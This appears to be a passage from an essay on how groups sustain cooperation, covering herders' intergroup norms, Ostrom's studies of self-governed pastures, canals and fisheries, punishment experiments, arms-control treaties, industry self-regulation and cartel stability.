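Handley and Mathew also told the Kenyan herders stories about a person who could help or harm a stranger, and asked whether what the person did was right. The more the stranger's group differed culturally from the herders' own, the less often they thought the person ought to cooperate. Raising *F*ST from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the predicted chance that they would approve of cooperation. Geographic distance had no significant effect, but it was so closely correlated with cultural difference (0.93) that the two are hard to separate. Cooperation could also lead to cultural similarity, since groups on good terms may mix more and grow alike.

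Differences in norms about raiding predicted these answers best. Among the Turkana, one of the four peoples, norms forbid stealing cattle from other Turkana, who number nearly a million, but encourage raids on other ethnic groups. In one Turkana area, raiding causes half of deaths among adult men.

In 2007, Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles modelled how generosity and hostility of this kind might have evolved together, a combination they called parochial altruism. Their simulated people live in small groups and differ in two inherited traits.

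| | Helps own group at a cost | Looks after himself |
|---|---|---|
| **Hostile to outsiders** | Pays for helping, loses trade, and fights for the group | Loses trade but won't fight |
| **Tolerant of outsiders** | Pays for helping and trades | Trades and pays nothing |

In the model, people who trade with outsiders and contribute nothing to their own group do best within it. Generous people who aren't hostile to outsiders lose out to free-riders, and hostile people who aren't generous give up trade without winning wars. But a group with many people who are both generous and hostile can defeat its neighbours and take their land, so the two traits can spread together. The simulated populations tended to have either many such people and frequent wars, or few of them and plenty of trade. The model shows only that this could have happened. Direct evidence of war before farming is scarce, and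 some researchers doubt that war was common enough to have this effect.

Stronger cooperation inside groups can leave everyone worse off. Suppose two groups of ten people share a pasture worth 100. If nobody fights, each group gets half, or 5 per person. If everyone in one group gives up 3 to fight and the other group does nothing, the fighters take the whole pasture and end with 7 each, while the others get nothing. The second group therefore fights too. The groups are now evenly matched and divide the pasture as before, but each person has only 2 left.

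Each group had to overcome free-riding to fight at all, because every member would rather leave the fighting to the other nine. If neither group had overcome it, everyone would have kept 5. Competition between groups rewards cooperation within them, but in a contest like this one the groups use up the gains fighting each other. If they compete to grow more food or make better dyes, other people may benefit too.

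The same logic applies to groups within groups. Peace among the Turkana lets them raid in parties that average 315 men, mostly not close relatives. Uniting two hostile peoples under one set of rules can end the raids between them, but may also create a stronger army to use against a third. Rivalry can extend cooperation to larger groups only while there is another group to compete with, and humanity as a whole has no such rival.

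Hostility at the boundary isn't inevitable. The Rendille, another of the four peoples, don't raid the neighbouring Samburu. Those whom Handley and Mathew questioned approved of cooperating with a Samburu more often than with a Rendille from another clan, even though the other clan is culturally closer to them. The Samburu are more numerous and stronger in war, so the Rendille depend on their friendship. Handley and Mathew suggest that Rendille elders may have settled on these norms through discussion.

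## When have the users of a shared resource governed it themselves?

For centuries, users of pastures, canals and fisheries have settled their norms by talking, as Rendille elders may have done. Some users wrote down their rules and kept books of fines, so historians can check how often people cheated and how much they were fined.

### Pastures with rules

Hardin's pasture is open to everyone, but only people who had inherited or received a right of use could graze animals on English village commons, as Buck (1985) explains in *No Tragedy on the Commons*. Many villages also had stints, which limited how many animals each user could graze. At Laxton in Nottinghamshire, a jury of the manor court set the rules, according to the University of Nottingham's *Grazing, pasture and common land*. Cottagers with no land in the open fields could keep 20 sheep on the common. In 1667 the court fined a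 man 5 shillings for "having more in summer than he maintained in winter." At Wymeswold, the fines went to the parish church (Leicestershire Archaeological and Historical Society, 2024).

Not all of these commons ran well. Buck attributes their decline partly to widespread abuse of the rules, along with land reform and the industrial revolution. *The Tragedy of the Commons: Twenty-Two Years Later* (Feeny, Berkes and colleagues, 1990) concludes that English villages regulated their commons effectively only some of the time. It also finds that Hardin was right about resources that were open to all, such as whales in the open ocean. But in many of its cases, the resource became open only after someone, often a colonial government, had destroyed an older system of communal control.

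Feeny and colleagues trace Hardin's conclusion to four assumptions: anyone may use the resource, nothing restrains the users, they want more than it can supply, and they cannot change the rules. The last assumption is probably the least realistic, because real herders are likely to meet and discuss what to do after a few bad years.

In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) said his biggest mistake was leaving out the word "unmanaged." He now wrote that a managed commons might work or fail, but an unmanaged one was still certain to be ruined. He described management as either "socialism or the privatism of free enterprise," which leaves little room for villagers who own a pasture together and make their own rules.

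### Cows in Törbel

*Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) provides the best-known evidence that such villagers can succeed. It compares shared resources that their users had managed for generations. One is the summer pasture of Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people that the anthropologist Robert Netting studied. In 1483, the villagers formed an association to regulate the pasture. They barred outsiders who bought land in the village from using the pasture without the members' consent.

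A regulation of 1517 says that nobody may send more cows up the mountain than he can feed over the winter, the same rule that the man at Laxton broke. A farmer with enough hay for three cows can send three. The hay comes from privately owned meadows, so a farmer can't get a larger share of the common just by buying another cow. (The rule would presumably stop working if hay from elsewhere became cheap.)

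Checking that families keep to the limit takes little effort. The same herdsmen tend all the cows and have to count them immediately, because each family's share of the summer's cheese depends on how many it sent. A local official can impose substantial fines on anyone over the limit and keeps half the money. Nobody seems to have counted how often the limit is broken, but Ostrom reports that overuse of Swiss alpine meadows is rare and that Törbel's land has stayed productive for centuries.

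The rules may not be the only reason these pastures lasted. Until the nineteenth century, late marriage, celibacy and emigration also limited the number of people who depended on the land. Even so, Netting (1993) points out in *Unequal Commoners and Uncommon Equity* that European community pastures of this kind were never open access and lasted for centuries without apparent damage.

### Water in Valencia

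Farmers around the Spanish city of Valencia share a more tempting resource, irrigation water. Rain is scarce, crops die without irrigation, and anyone beside a canal can open a gate. A group of 84 farmers met in a monastery in 1435 to write rules for two canals. Some of the rules were already old.

When water is short, each farm takes its turn in a fixed order along the canal. On his turn, a farmer may take as much water as his crops need, as long as he wastes none, and then the next farmer opens his gate. Anyone who misses his turn waits for the next round, so the next farmer in line is usually working nearby, watching for the water and for anyone who takes too long. Paid guards also patrol the canals under an elected head called the syndic, who must farm land on the canal himself and can lose his job if he is unfair.

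The syndics of seven canals hold a court every Thursday outside the cathedral. They hear disputes without lawyers, in front of many onlookers, and decide on the spot. A syndic does not judge disputes that involve their own canal.

Books of fines survive for 1443 and 1486 from Castellón, a nearby town with a similar system. Guards and farmers brought 441 successful charges in 1443 and 499 in 1486, and about 200 a year were for taking water illegally. Ostrom estimates that roughly 1,000 irrigators each had about 25 chances a year to steal water, so the recorded thefts amounted to about 0.8% of 25,000 chances. If the guards missed three out of four thefts, the true rate was still only 3.2%.

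The fines for stealing water were usually a few pennies, though the rules allowed much larger ones. Two thirds of the people fined in a year did not appear in the book of fines again. A farmer whose crop was dying could steal once, pay a little, suffer some embarrassment and go back to obeying the rules. Someone was caught stealing water about every other day, so under a grim trigger, in which everyone stops cooperating after the first defection, the system would have collapsed within days.

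Light fines may even have been good policy. The Economic History Society's *Water Theft As Social Insurance*, on trials in the Spanish town of Mula, argues that allowing some thefts can make a community better off, because a desperate farmer gains more from the water than his neighbours lose. This works only if heavier penalties for repeat offenders deter everyone else.

Valencia's irrigators may not have governed themselves as equals. Ostrom relied on historians who admired their self-government, and many Spanish specialists think those historians exaggerated it. The count of fines doesn't depend on that dispute, but it comes from only two years in one town.

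### Two fisheries that failed

Fishers at Alanya, on Turkey's southern coast, solved a similar problem within about 15 years. They agreed on a list of fishing sites far enough apart not to interfere with one another, drew lots for starting positions and then rotated through the sites. If someone took a better site out of turn, the fisher whose turn it was would find them there.

The fishers at Bodrum, 400 kilometres away, never managed to govern their fishery themselves. The inshore fishery had done well until the 1970s, when the government encouraged some fishers to build trawlers and rarely enforced a law requiring trawlers to stay at least three miles offshore. The trawlers made money at first, which attracted more boats. By 1983, about 400 fishers belonged to six groups with different interests, including small-boat fishers, trawler crews, spear-fishers and charter-boat operators who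 caught fish to feed tourists. A cooperative had tried to settle their disputes and then disappeared.

The total catch at Bodrum stayed about the same, and the fish survived, at least for the time being. But each boat caught much less for the same effort, and the fleet as a whole spent more than it earned. Ostrom thinks the mixture of groups made agreement especially hard, because almost any limit on equipment would have favoured one group over another. The fishers also had no easy way to make an agreement binding.

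Officials managed Newfoundland's much larger cod fishery, and the results led to its closure in 1992. Coastal villages had their own rules about who could fish where and with what gear. In 1990, Ostrom warned that Canada's government might destroy these rules by imposing a uniform policy without putting anything effective in their place. She agreed that the deep-sea fishery, where villagers had no control over access, needed government limits.

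Canada had taken control of waters out to 200 miles in 1977, which removed most foreign boats, but its own trawler fleet expanded. The trawlers' catches stayed high because they could find the remaining shoals, and officials took these catches partly as evidence that fish were plentiful. Inshore fishers complained during the 1980s that their catches were falling. In 1989, government scientists advised a limit of about 125,000 tonnes, but the minister, facing the loss of thousands of jobs, set it at 235,000. The moratorium was supposed to last two years but lasted until 2024.

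Village rules alone would not have saved the cod, because they did not apply to the trawlers. But the people who first noticed the decline had little say in setting the catch limit.

### The eight design principles

The rules of the lasting institutions varied widely, even between nearby irrigation systems, but Ostrom found eight broader features they shared, which she called design principles. The eighth applies only to resources that are part of larger systems.

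| Principle | What it requires | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Clear boundaries** | Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends | People who hold back don't lose the benefit to outsiders |
| **2. Rules that fit local conditions** | Limits suit the resource, and people who take more contribute more | The rules are workable, and users have less reason to resent them |
| **3. A say for users** | Most people who live under the rules can help change them | People who know the resource can correct mistakes |
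| **4. Monitoring** | The monitors are users or answer to users | Each user can see that the others are complying, and can get rid of a lazy guard |
| **5. Graduated sanctions** | Penalties start small and rise for serious or repeated breaches | An honest person who slips comes back, and a habitual cheat faces growing costs |
| **6. Cheap ways to settle disputes** | Users can get a quick local ruling | Disagreement about what a rule means doesn't become an excuse for ignoring it |
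| **7. A right to organise** | Governments don't challenge the users' right to make rules | Someone who dislikes a local rule can't get officials to overturn it |
| **8. Nested levels** | Small groups belong to larger ones with their own tasks | Each problem reaches a body that covers everyone involved |

Monitoring was the most puzzling of these. A farmer who watches the canal gives up his own evening, while everyone benefits if he catches a thief. Watching is therefore a public good, and we would expect free-riding to ruin it just as it ruins the pasture.

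Ostrom found that monitoring was less of a burden on the individual than this suggests, and more beneficial. In a rotation system, the person who would lose most from someone else's cheating is already there. Guards often keep part of the fines. In the Japanese villages she describes, mounted "detectives" could demand cash and sake from trespassers on the common. Monitoring is also useful to the person doing it when nobody is cheating. Most people will keep to a rule if they believe that others are doing so, and a farmer who sees his neighbours close their gates on time learns that they aren't taking advantage of him.

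Small penalties work for a related reason. A detective in the village of Hirano once caught thirty people, some of them heads of leading families, cutting poles on a closed common. They needed the poles for their vegetables and thought the headman had set the opening day too late. Their penalty was a donation to the village school. A harsh fine would have enforced what was probably a bad decision and lost the cooperation of thirty households.

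### Do the principles hold up?

Ostrom called her list "quite speculative" and declined to claim that every principle was necessary. She had chosen the successes because they had lasted. If every successful village had guards, we would learn little about whether guards help unless we also knew how many failed villages had them. She did compare the successes with failures such as Bodrum, which lacked most of the principles, but she had too few cases to isolate the effect of any one principle.

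In 2010, Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed 91 studies of community-managed resources and found good support for the principles overall. They also split three of the principles in two. For example, they separated clear boundaries around the users from clear boundaries around the resource, and monitoring the users from monitoring the resource. In some of the studies, researchers objected to fixed boundaries because herders in dry regions survive by letting one another use their pastures when the rains fail.

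In 2016, Jacopo Baggio and colleagues studied combinations of principles in 69 cases. Rules that suited local conditions, with contributions in proportion to what each user took, mattered for success in fisheries, forests and irrigation. The value of other principles depended on the resource. Clear limits on who could take part mattered more for resources that move, such as fish, and monitoring mattered more for those that stay in place.

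These reviews are larger than Ostrom's sample but share some of its problems. Researchers don't pick villages at random, and they seldom write about groups that never managed to organise. A researcher who already knows that a forest is thriving may also look harder for rules that explain it. *The Drama of the Commons*, which reviews three decades of such research, describes some histories that ended in tragedy, some that ended well, and many in between.

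Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld avoided part of this problem in a 2010 study by comparing 49 groups that managed forest under the same programme in Ethiopia. They had members play a cooperation game and then counted young trees in each group's forest. Groups with more conditional cooperators, people who contribute if others do, had healthier forests, and their members spent more time on patrol. These results fit Ostrom's account of monitoring well, although living in a group that works may also make people more cooperative.

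### Talking, fining and taking revenge

Laboratory experiments can vary one thing at a time. In 1992, Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner had groups of eight people divide their tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource that yielded less per token as the group put more into it. The table shows what share of the greatest possible gain from the resource the groups achieved, after the cost of any fines, when each player had plenty of tokens.

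| What the groups could do | Share of the greatest possible gain |
|---|---|
| **Neither talk nor fine** | 21% |
| **Fine one another, but not talk** | 9% |
| **Talk once** | 55% |
| **Talk repeatedly** | 73% |
| **Talk once, with a system of fines imposed on them** | 67% |
| **Talk once and choose their own system of fines** | 90% |

Talk made a large difference, although standard theory predicts that it should make none. Fines without talk left players worse off than having no fines, because they spent more on punishing than they gained from better behaviour. Groups that chose their own fines broke their agreements only 4% of the time, so they rarely needed to use them, compared with 42% for groups that had the same choice and declined. However, only a few groups made this choice, and those that adopted fines may have been more cooperative to begin with.

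Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested punishment by itself in 2000. Players in groups of four could contribute money to a shared pool. Each unit contributed returned 0.4 units to every member, so free-riding increased a player's own earnings but reduced the group's total. In groups that stayed together, contributions without punishment fell to about 15% of players' money by the tenth round. When players could pay to reduce one another's earnings, contributions reached about 90%. People punished free-riders even when they would never meet them again.

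Punishing others costs players money, and in a short game this can cancel out most of the gains from the cooperation it produces. Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton extended the game to 50 rounds in 2008. Groups that could punish then earned clearly more than groups that could not, because players rarely had to punish one another once they believed the threat.

The Fehr and Gächter result depended on who was playing. In the same year, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar game with 1,120 people, mostly students, in 16 cities. When players could punish each other, those in Boston contributed an average of 18 units out of 20, and those in Athens contributed 5.7. In every city some people punished free-riders. In cities such as Athens and Muscat, players also punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more, about as heavily as they punished free-riders.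 Some of this was probably revenge by free-riders who had been punished earlier. Punishing contributors was more common in societies where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging and where the rule of law was weaker.

Players in these games did not know who had punished them, so they could not respond to the right person, and punishers did not have to give a reason. In Valencia, an accuser had to make his case in public, before judges who farmed on other canals. This makes it harder to punish someone out of spite, which may be why lasting commons so often have courts as well as fines.

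### Governments and quotas

Users can govern a shared resource better than the state if officials know less than they do or can't enforce the rules. Nepal nationalised its forests in 1957 to stop deforestation. Villagers lost control of forests they had protected, the state could not guard them, and people cut trees faster than before. The government began returning control to villagers in 1976. In a New England fishery, according to Feeny and colleagues, officials set more than 100 different catch limits, which fishers widely broke.

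Private ownership doesn't always protect a resource either. The mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that the sole owner of a whale population might profit from killing all of it. If whales multiply by at most 5% a year and money in the bank earns 8%, the owner makes more money by selling every whale and banking the proceeds.

A tradable quota combines government limits with private rights. The government sets a total catch for the year and gives each fisher a share, which the fisher can usually sell. Some English stints had also become tradable. *Stints and sustainability* (Winchester and Straughton, 2010) describes how a numerical limit turned a grazing right attached to a farm into one that its owner could sell separately.

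A guaranteed share of the catch removes the reason to hurry. In the early 1990s, Alaska's halibut fishery limited only the total catch, so boats raced to catch as much as possible before officials closed the season, which had shrunk to two or three days a year. After the fishery switched to individual quotas in 1995, the season lasted about eight months. The owner of a share also gains when stocks recover. A 1% share entitles its owner to 10 tonnes if the total catch is 1,000 tonnes, and 15 tonnes if it rises to 1,500.

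Quotas don't remove the temptation to cheat, though, so someone still has to weigh the catch. The owner of a 1% share who secretly lands an extra tonne keeps all of it and bears about 1% of the damage, much like one of a hundred herders who adds an animal to a shared pasture.

In 2008, Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham compared 11,135 fisheries, 121 of which had adopted catch shares. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch had fallen below a tenth of its previous maximum. By 2003, fisheries with catch shares were about half as likely to have collapsed as the rest. Fisheries that adopted catch shares may have been healthier or better run already, but the advantage remained when the three compared fisheries of similar kinds and looked at how each changed over time.

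Critics pointed out that catches are a poor measure of how many fish are left, as the trawler catches off Newfoundland had shown. They also pointed out that a quota system combines a limit on the total catch with private shares of it, so the limit may be what protects the fish. The economist Daniel Bromley argued in 2009 that the limit was responsible, and that governments were giving away public property for no good reason. In 2010, Timothy Essington examined 15 North American programmes using more direct measures of fish populations. On average, the populations did no better under shares, but catches varied less from year to year, stayed closer to the official limit, and involved less waste.

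Shares therefore seem good at stopping a race and making a limit easier to keep, but they can't make up for a limit that is too high. They also favor the first recipients, who get something valuable for free, while later entrants have to buy their shares.

### Rules at several levels

One village can regulate a pasture that it alone uses. If several villages share a pasture, it may be overgrazed even when each village enforces limits on its own members. Ostrom reports that some of the rare cases of overuse in the Alps arose this way, where several villages used one pasture without a common set of rules.

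Valencia's farmers govern their irrigation canals at two levels. The farmers on each canal elect a syndic and settle matters that concern only them, such as maintenance. The seven syndics meet as a committee to decide when to start low-water procedures on all the canals. The committee doesn't need to know about local problems such as a leaking gate.

Governing everything at the highest level can also fail. Water users near Los Angeles saved several overused groundwater basins by negotiating limits for each one. In the desert to the northeast, an agency founded in 1960 treated some fifteen basins as one and tried to settle everyone's water rights in a single lawsuit. Residents could not agree on which basins were short of water, and the suit stopped in 1974 without settling any rights.

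Higher levels of government can also undo what local users have built. In the Sri Lankan village of Mawelle, fishers took turns using large nets from a beach that had room for only two at a time. Eight people owned each net. With 20 nets there were 160 shares, so two brothers who inherited one share would each get 1/320 of the catch. If they helped build a 21st net and took a full share each, they would each get 1/168, at the expense of everyone else. A 1933 law limited the village to the nets then in use, of which 32 were registered, but officials did not enforce it. By 1945 there were 71 nets, though 20 to 30 would have been enough. In 1946 a government agent agreed to a higher limit of 77, which slowed the growth, but in the 1960s local faction leaders persuaded politicians to let them add more. When the other fishers tried to keep the new nets out of the rotation, police made sure they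 were included, and the total eventually reached 108.

Governments can help users govern a shared resource without taking over. England's Commons Act of 2006 lets users of common land set up councils with legal powers to regulate grazing. History & Policy (2011) describes the Act as a response to overgrazing in the uplands, where the old manor courts had mostly disappeared.

In *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (2003), Thomas Dietz, Ostrom and Paul Stern wrote that shared resources are easiest to govern when users can monitor the resource and one another with little effort, when the resource, the technology and the number of users change slowly, when people meet often and know one another, when they can easily keep outsiders out, and when they support enforcement. Few places meet all of these conditions, and global resources such as the climate meet hardly any. Billions of people use the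 atmosphere and most of them never meet, the damage often falls on people who did not cause it, and nobody can be kept out.

For global resources, the three recommended good information that all sides trust, forums for dealing with conflict, a mixture of local, national and international institutions, and rules that can change as people learn. But Ostrom and four other researchers had pointed out two further difficulties in 1999. States generally have to consent to a rule before it binds them, so those that profit most from overuse can hold out for special treatment. And people have only one planet to experiment with, whereas a village whose rules failed could copy its neighbours or, at worst, move.

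## When have rival firms and states kept to limits on their competition?

Rival states have sometimes agreed not to build weapons they could afford, even though no state has to accept a rule it dislikes. Companies have let competitors inspect their plants. Some of these agreements limited competition for decades, while under others parties secretly cheated for years. In each case, as in a race to develop a technology, a party could gain by breaking the limits it had agreed to.

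### Battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building or planning battleships that would outclass the others' fleets. In February 1922, they signed a treaty in Washington with France and Italy that capped each navy's total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers. According to EBSCO, the caps were 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The five also agreed to build almost no new ships of these types for ten years. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025) says they had to scrap more than 1.6 million tons, nearly as much as they could keep.

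Japan accepted a limit of three fifths of the American tonnage partly because its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the American fleet would shrink too, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains. The American economy was much larger, so an unlimited race would probably have left Japan with an even smaller fraction of American tonnage.

An extra battleship was hard to hide because it took about three years to build in a shipyard that foreign officers could watch. If one navy had started one, the others could have started their own long before it went to sea. But the treaty allowed a navy to build any number of smaller warships of up to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, as Costlow (2022) notes in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*. All five navies then built cruisers of about that size, and some secretly exceeded the weight limit.

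In 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit cruisers as well. By then many Japanese officers resented Japan's lower ratio, and in December 1934 Japan openly withdrew from the Washington treaty, giving the required two years' notice. Its withdrawal ended the battleship limits in 1936, after 14 years. The next year Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

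### Nuclear weapons

In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each could detect such tests from a distance, for example by sampling the air for fallout. Underground tests were easier to mistake for earthquakes, and the two superpowers could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so the treaty did not ban them. The three countries have kept to the ban, but about two thirds of all American and Soviet tests took place after it, underground. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race.

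The first US-Soviet agreement to limit long-range missiles, in 1972, froze the number of launchers, which satellites could count, but didn't limit how many warheads each missile carried. Both countries fitted missiles with several warheads, and their arsenals kept growing for more than a decade. Later treaties let inspectors in. Under one signed in 1987, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles while each other's inspectors watched.

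The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986. The United States and Russia now have about 10,500 between them, nearly 90% of the world's total, according to TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired*. Arms control treaties explain only part of the decline, because both governments wanted smaller arsenals anyway once the Cold War ended.

New START, the last of these treaties, took effect in 2011. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers (NTD, *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*, 2026). Each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. The Republic reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but promised to respect the caps.

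In September 2025, Russia offered to keep to New START's caps for another year, without verification. President Trump said this "sounds like a good idea to me," according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, but he never took up the offer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump wants a deal that includes China. China refuses because it has only a fraction as many warheads as Russia or the United States, as The New Arab's *New START treaty expires, removing constraints on Russia and US nuclear arms* (2026) reports.

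The three countries therefore face the same problem of setting ratios that divided the naval powers. China has around 600 warheads and is adding about 100 a year. An equal cap of 1,550 would let it more than double its arsenal, while a cap near 600 would require the other two to scrap most of theirs. A lower cap for China alone would repeat the arrangement that Japan came to resent.

The three leaders discussed nuclear weapons for part of an 80-minute meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks." Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), notes that the five main nuclear powers have held a similar dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. No negotiations on limits were under way by December.

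### A ban without inspectors

The text of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 goes further than the nuclear treaties because it bans an entire class of weapons. The United States had given up its germ weapons in 1969. That was a fairly small sacrifice for a country with nuclear weapons, and the United States had reason to discourage poorer countries from acquiring a deadly weapon they could afford.

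The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Satellites are little help in detecting breaches, because the equipment that makes a vaccine can also grow anthrax. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its secret programme, much of it in institutes that posed as civilian laboratories. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

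In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Two years later, Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site on the same day.

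Fear may have driven the Soviet biological weapons programme as much as the hope of an advantage. Ken Alibek, once a senior official in the programme, wrote that he had believed the Americans were also violating the Biological Weapons Convention until he toured their abandoned facilities in 1991. Inspections could have reassured each side when the other was complying, as well as exposing violations.

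### Whales and the ozone layer

From the 1940s, the countries that hunted whales in the Antarctic shared a yearly quota, at first 16,000 "blue whale units." One blue whale, two fin whales or six sei whales made a unit. Since no country had a guaranteed share until the 1960s, the fleets raced one another for the total, as Alaska's halibut boats later did. Because a single quota covered all species, crews also had no reason to spare a rare blue whale they met. Any country could exempt itself from a new limit by filing an objection.

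Until 1972, the inspectors on a whaling factory ship came from the ship's own country. Soviet fleets killed more than 48,000 humpback whales in the Southern Hemisphere after the Second World War but reported only 2,710. Russian biologists revealed this in the 1990s by publishing the real records. Trevor Branch and colleagues estimated in 2004 that hunting had cut the number of Antarctic blue whales from about 239,000 to a few hundred. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission, where whaling countries were in the minority, voted to suspend commercial whaling.

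The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, was far more successful and included far more countries. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, because they destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined, and the use of ozone-destroying chemicals has fallen by about 99%.

Restraint was hardly a dilemma for the United States, the largest user, because it stood to gain even by cutting alone. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the agreement's cuts would cost the country 21 billion dollars and bring it 3,575 billion in benefits, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the cuts alone, it would still have gained 1,373 billion. These estimates depend on the value the agency put on lives over more than a century, but even if they were 60 times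 too high, cutting alone would still have been worthwhile.

Other countries had less to gain, but the agreement gave them further reasons to join. Members stopped buying CFCs from countries outside it, and later stopped buying products that contained them, so staying out became more costly as more countries joined. Richer members helped pay for poorer ones to switch. Companies such as DuPont, the largest CFC producer, could also sell the substitutes.

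Anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned type, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. The next year, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

### When one plant's accident threatens all

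In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and the public lost trust in every company that ran one. That year, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. The title of Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to how an accident at one company could hurt them all.

Operators were tempted to defect by saving money on safety while relying on other plants to protect the industry's reputation. INPO made this difficult through regular inspections, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which studied the institute as a possible model for oil companies. In about 2010, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A typical team had about 20 people, two thirds of them on loan from the industry, and spent two weeks at the plant.

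INPO keeps its grades from the public, but once a year its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and read out each site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 meant shutting the plant down. Utilities with better grades also paid less for insurance, and a utility that left INPO would probably have lost its coverage.

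INPO also had the support of a government regulator. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. The company's answers did not satisfy INPO, and peer pressure alone failed to fix the problem for more than two years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then ordered the plant to close. When an INPO panel condemned the company's plan for reopening it, several top executives lost their jobs.

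*Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015), a talk by a former head of INPO, reports that plants raised their output from 63% to 92% of its potential. The United States has not had another accident comparable to Three Mile Island. However, government regulation also became stricter and operators gained experience, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Inspections also missed problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

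Safety also paid better than the utilities may have expected. In Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026), an INPO executive says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about 10 million dollars. Ellis adds that the utilities served different regions, hardly competed, used almost the same technology and had few secrets to protect. Newcomers may not share these interests. In April 2026, only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026) reports that TerraPower joined the institute itself in July, the first advanced-reactor company to do so.

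In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989, the industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of codes with more than 100 management practices. Every member had to adopt the codes, but each chose its own targets and assessed its own progress. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist."

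*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies, using official data on toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. The study weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and type. Members polluted more than similar companies at the start and improved no faster afterwards, and in some analyses they improved more slowly. The trade association had expelled nobody for breaking the programme's codes. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, so a study of members alone would have made the programme look like a success.

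King and Lenox suggest that the companies were protecting their shared reputation, which they could improve without reducing their pollution. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later estimated that Responsible Care raised members' toxic pollution by about 16% but cut their accidents by about two thirds. This fits the suggestion well, because an explosion is much more likely to make the news than a small rise in routine emissions.

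By 2002, the association had replaced the old codes and required outside checks on security, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The oil-spill commission judges the programme more favourably than King and Lenox do, crediting pressure from leading firms with getting laggards to comply. But it also describes voluntary schemes that failed without a regulator's backing. In 2004, for example, American officials let large investment banks assess their own risks. They ended the scheme during the 2008 financial crisis, judging it a failure.

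### Cartels

The members of a cartel are in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose *n* equal firms share a yearly profit of Π. A firm that secretly cuts its price takes all of Π for one year, after which the cartel collapses and nobody profits. By the same reasoning as for grim trigger, a firm stays loyal if its weight on the next year is

*w* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Two firms need a weight of at least 0.5, five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9. Larger cartels should therefore be harder to sustain.

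Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed studies of cartels and found average lifespans of 3.7 to 10 years. Lifespans varied widely in a sample from the 1990s, in which many cartels lasted a year, about twice as many lasted four to six years, and a few lasted for decades. *How Long Do Cartels Last in Developing Countries?* examined 120 cartels that Brazil punished and found an average lifespan of four years, but about a fifth lasted less than three months.

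Cheating seems to be a smaller problem than the theory implies. Levenstein and Suslow studied 50 cartels in 19 industries. New competitors broke up just over a third of them, disputes over how to share the gains ended about a quarter, and cheating ended fewer than a tenth. Cheating looks more important in some larger surveys, but those count cheating and disagreement together.

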